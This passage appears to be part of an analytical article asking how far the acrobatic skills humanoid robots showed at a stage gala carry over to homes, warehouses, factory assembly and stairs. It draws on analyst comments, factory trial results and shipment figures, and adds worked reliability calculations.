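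For a stage flip, the reference motion and the floor are known, and the robot's weight hardly changes. In simulation, the robot practises the same two seconds on every attempt. In a kitchen, 20 kinds of object in 10 positions on 5 kinds of surface make 1,000 combinations, and changes in lighting or objects partly hidden behind others add more. A robot doesn't need separate training for each combination, but it has to recognise what is different and adjust.

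Touch adds another difficulty. If a robot's hand behaves like a spring of stiffness *k* and aims a distance Δ*x* too far into an object, it presses with a force

*F* = *k* × Δ*x*

A robot hand with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre pushes with 25 newtons when it is 5 millimetres out of position, enough to knock over a glass. At 500 newtons per metre the force is only 2.5 newtons, but a hand that soft sags under a load and is harder to place accurately. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, told Quanta Magazine that an arm writing on a whiteboard should be soft in the direction of the board and stiff along it. Engineers have been able to do this for decades, but they need to know a lot about the robot and the task beforehand. Most learned controllers deal with force only indirectly. A common workaround is to move slowly, which is partly why Atlas, which looks like a gymnast on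 an open floor, becomes very slow when it handles car parts.

Progress on chores has still been fast. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the American company Figure tested its robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. If a chore has ten steps that are equally likely to succeed, 56% overall means about 94% per step. Reaching 80% overall would require about 98% per step.

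The evidence for Unitree's own robots is thinner. In *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever*, Chen (2026) repeats a story from his host at the company, in which Wang asked a G1 running the AI model GPT-6 to fetch a bottle of water from another room, and the robot slowly did so.

### Sceptics and analysts on the gala

Georg Stieler, who has doubts about the robots' autonomy, also doubts that the routine shows much about how useful they would be at work. In a statement quoted by The Irish Times, he said that because stage dances need so little perception, they have "little bearing on reliability in unstructured environments", which he considers a requirement for factories. This objection is stronger for homes than for factories, where engineers can fix the lighting, the layout and the position of each part. But a factory robot has to work for much longer than a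 stage robot. An eight-hour shift is as long as 120 four-minute acts, and a G1's battery would run out about every two hours.

Stieler adds that hand skills are advancing more slowly than locomotion. Five months later, Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) similarly concluded that walking, visual navigation and route planning were maturing, but that grasping, turning and assembling objects repeatedly and precisely remained harder.

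Jonathan Hurst, co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, thinks a robot's shape misleads viewers. A person who can dance can usually also open a door and carry a tray, so people assume a dancing humanoid can too, though they wouldn't assume this of a dancing robot arm. He says in Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* that some start-ups exploit this assumption to raise money. Hurst competes with those start-ups, but he is just as frank about the limits of his own company's robot.

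Reyk Knuhtsen, a market analyst at SemiAnalysis, takes a position between Wang and the sceptics. He told CNBC that people should take the robots seriously after the gala and that they could eventually exceed human physical abilities. But he expects the next stage to depend on better reasoning, longer tasks and combining several actions into a chore, as Ngo reports. The ten-step calculation shows why task length matters so much.

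Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia sees more direct promise in the performance. He thinks the flips and weapon handling suggest an aptitude for physically demanding work with tools, but that robots must prove reliable around people before they do housework or help with healthcare. *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) quotes him naming warehouses, factories and ports as places where more mature humanoids could do heavy lifting and mundane tasks. Su may be overestimating the hand skills shown at the gala, since gripping a staff takes much less finger dexterity than using most tools.

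### From formations to warehouses

The gala's positioning technology is the part most likely to be useful in a warehouse. A robot that can find its place again after a backflip should cope with a collision or a slippery patch of floor. Coordination will need more work. The gala routine followed a fixed script, so the software didn't have to handle unpredictable orders, work around people blocking aisles, or give a broken robot's work to another one, as it would in a warehouse.

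Fast running would be less useful at work than it seems. Suppose a robot takes 15 seconds to pick up a box, carries it 30 metres and takes another 15 seconds to put it down. At a walking speed of 1 metre per second, the job takes 60 seconds. At the gala's top running speed of 4 metres per second, it takes 38.5 seconds, including time to speed up and brake. Quadrupling the speed therefore shortens the job by only 36%. A warehouse would also probably not let a robot that needs 2 metres to stop run among its staff.

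Humanoids work in logistics, but in small numbers. Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, of which 4.9%, or roughly 1,100, went to warehousing and logistics. Campbell reports that Agility has deployments with Toyota and the Latin American online retailer Mercado Libre.

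At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a Figure robot takes parts from containers, puts them in trolleys and pulls the trolleys. Campbell reports that an earlier model helped assemble 30,000 cars there in 2025. But a BMW logistics executive said in August 2026 the robots are "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

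None of these reports mentions large groups of humanoids running in formation. Warehouses have used coordinated fleets of wheeled robots for more than a decade, so a lack of group control is probably not what keeps humanoids out of them. The group control shown at the gala may become more valuable once each robot can pick things up well enough that a company would want two dozen of them.

### From staff fighting to assembly

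Fighting with a staff and fitting a part both require compliant control and a firm grip, but fitting a part requires much more precision. A staff can be a few centimetres off without spoiling the act, while a screw has to meet its hole to within a millimetre or so. In KungfuBot's tai chi trials, a real G1 was off by 37 millimetres on average. Assembly robots therefore need to see and feel the part, and they don't learn this by following a reference motion.

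The table compares results from factories. The G2 comes from PIABOT Robotics, and Aitu is a Chinese sewing technology company.

| Robot | Job | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aitu's humanoid | Separating pieces of fabric | 97% success with one type of fabric | Xinhua |
| G2 | Tasks at an electronics manufacturer | 2,283 in eight hours without an error | Xinhua |
| G2 | Tapping holes in seat-belt parts | 12.9 seconds at best, against about 18 for a worker | Xinhua |
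| Unitree's humanoids | Simple assembly in car factories | Less efficient than people; new tasks need retraining | Gasgoo |

The electronics trial is the best evidence of reliability. By the same calculation as for the gala, 2,283 successes imply an error rate of at most about 0.13%. A robot that succeeded 97% of the time would fail about 68 times in a shift of that length. The figures in the first three rows come from the makers, who presumably chose favourable jobs. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that the robots can perform individual processes well but can't run a whole production flow without people.

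Unitree's results are weaker, even though its robots have been in car factories since 2024. Three days before the gala, the company posted a video of a humanoid doing assembly in its own factory and called it "an actual deployment". Chen found that Unitree's prospectus describes the same project as a pilot and assembly as mainly manual. When he visited in November 2026, people still operated most of the machines on the motor-making floor.

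Unitree's factory uses few robots partly because they would save little money. Labour made up only about 8% of the company's production costs in 2025, so halving it would cut the total by only about 4%. A factory with higher wages would have more reason to use a slow robot. But Unitree has a strong incentive to show its humanoids building humanoids, and it says it has not moved beyond a pilot.

These results count against the idea that robots must move well before they can do useful work. The most successful robots in the table do one repetitive job at one workstation, where a backflip has no value. Some industrial robots don't have legs at all. In March 2026, a two-armed, wheeled robot from the Chinese company Galbot went through acceptance on a production line at the battery maker CATL, according to *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%* (杨, 2026). General Motors is also testing robots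 with arms and hands but no legs, and its product chief has said it isn't clear that legs are useful in a factory. Wang's prerequisite therefore applies mainly to jobs on stairs, on rough ground or in cramped buildings.

### From table vaults to stairs

Of all the gala moves, the table vaults look most like something a household robot would need, since vaulting and climbing stairs both depend on judging an obstacle's distance and height. But the tables stood in rehearsed positions, and the robots may have relied on a map. On an unfamiliar staircase, a robot has to measure each step as it climbs, and it has less room for error. SONIC's controller placed a real G1's feet an average of 54 millimetres off target, so a foot meant to clear the edge of a step by only 30 millimetres could easily catch on it.

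Unitree's history shows that vaulting and climbing stairs are separate skills. An H1 climbed stairs on video in March 2024, nearly two years before the G1s vaulted tables. The hard part is climbing every kind of staircase, including steep, worn, cluttered or badly lit ones.

In March 2026, Quanta Magazine asked two experts whether Agility's Digit or Boston Dynamics' Atlas could manage any set of stairs or any doorway. Hurst said "Not reliably," and Kuindersma didn't think the problem was "totally solved". These are opinions without success rates to support them, but both men know the robots well and had little to gain from understating their abilities.

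A fairly inexpensive test could show how reliably the G1 climbs unfamiliar stairs. Testers would try it on 60 staircases it had never climbed, with a harness to catch it and no software changes between attempts. If it climbed all 60, they could be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than one in 20 similar staircases. Even many successful vaults can't replace such a test.

### More work on stage

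The gala skills have transferred best to other performances. Counterpoint figures published in Gasgoo show that entertainment accounted for 33.6% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, data collection and research for 27%, and manufacturing for 12.8%. 杨 reports that the industrial share is rising, and UBTech, whose customers are mostly manufacturers, has raised its 2026 forecast for its Walker S robots from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000.

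Most of Unitree's humanoid revenue, 73.6% according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*, came from research and education rather than stage performances or factory work. Chen puts the share from factories and other industrial work at under 5% for the first nine months of 2025. He notes that at least half of what Unitree counts as "industry" comes from robots that give guided tours of companies.

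Xie Yipeng, who heads Unitree's industrial solutions, regards dance and kung fu shows as the company's commercial breakthrough. In Gasgoo's *Unitree's Xie Yipeng* (2026), he says that teaching a robot to dance and find its place on stage should take about as much time and money as teaching a human dancer. The kung fu routine took three months and a team of engineers to prepare, so it probably fell far short of that standard. Simpler shows may meet it, especially with software that lets customers arrange the moves themselves. Even this market is uncertain, however. Unitree (宇树科技) warns investors in its prospectus that falling demand for rented robots could lead to price competition among manufacturers.
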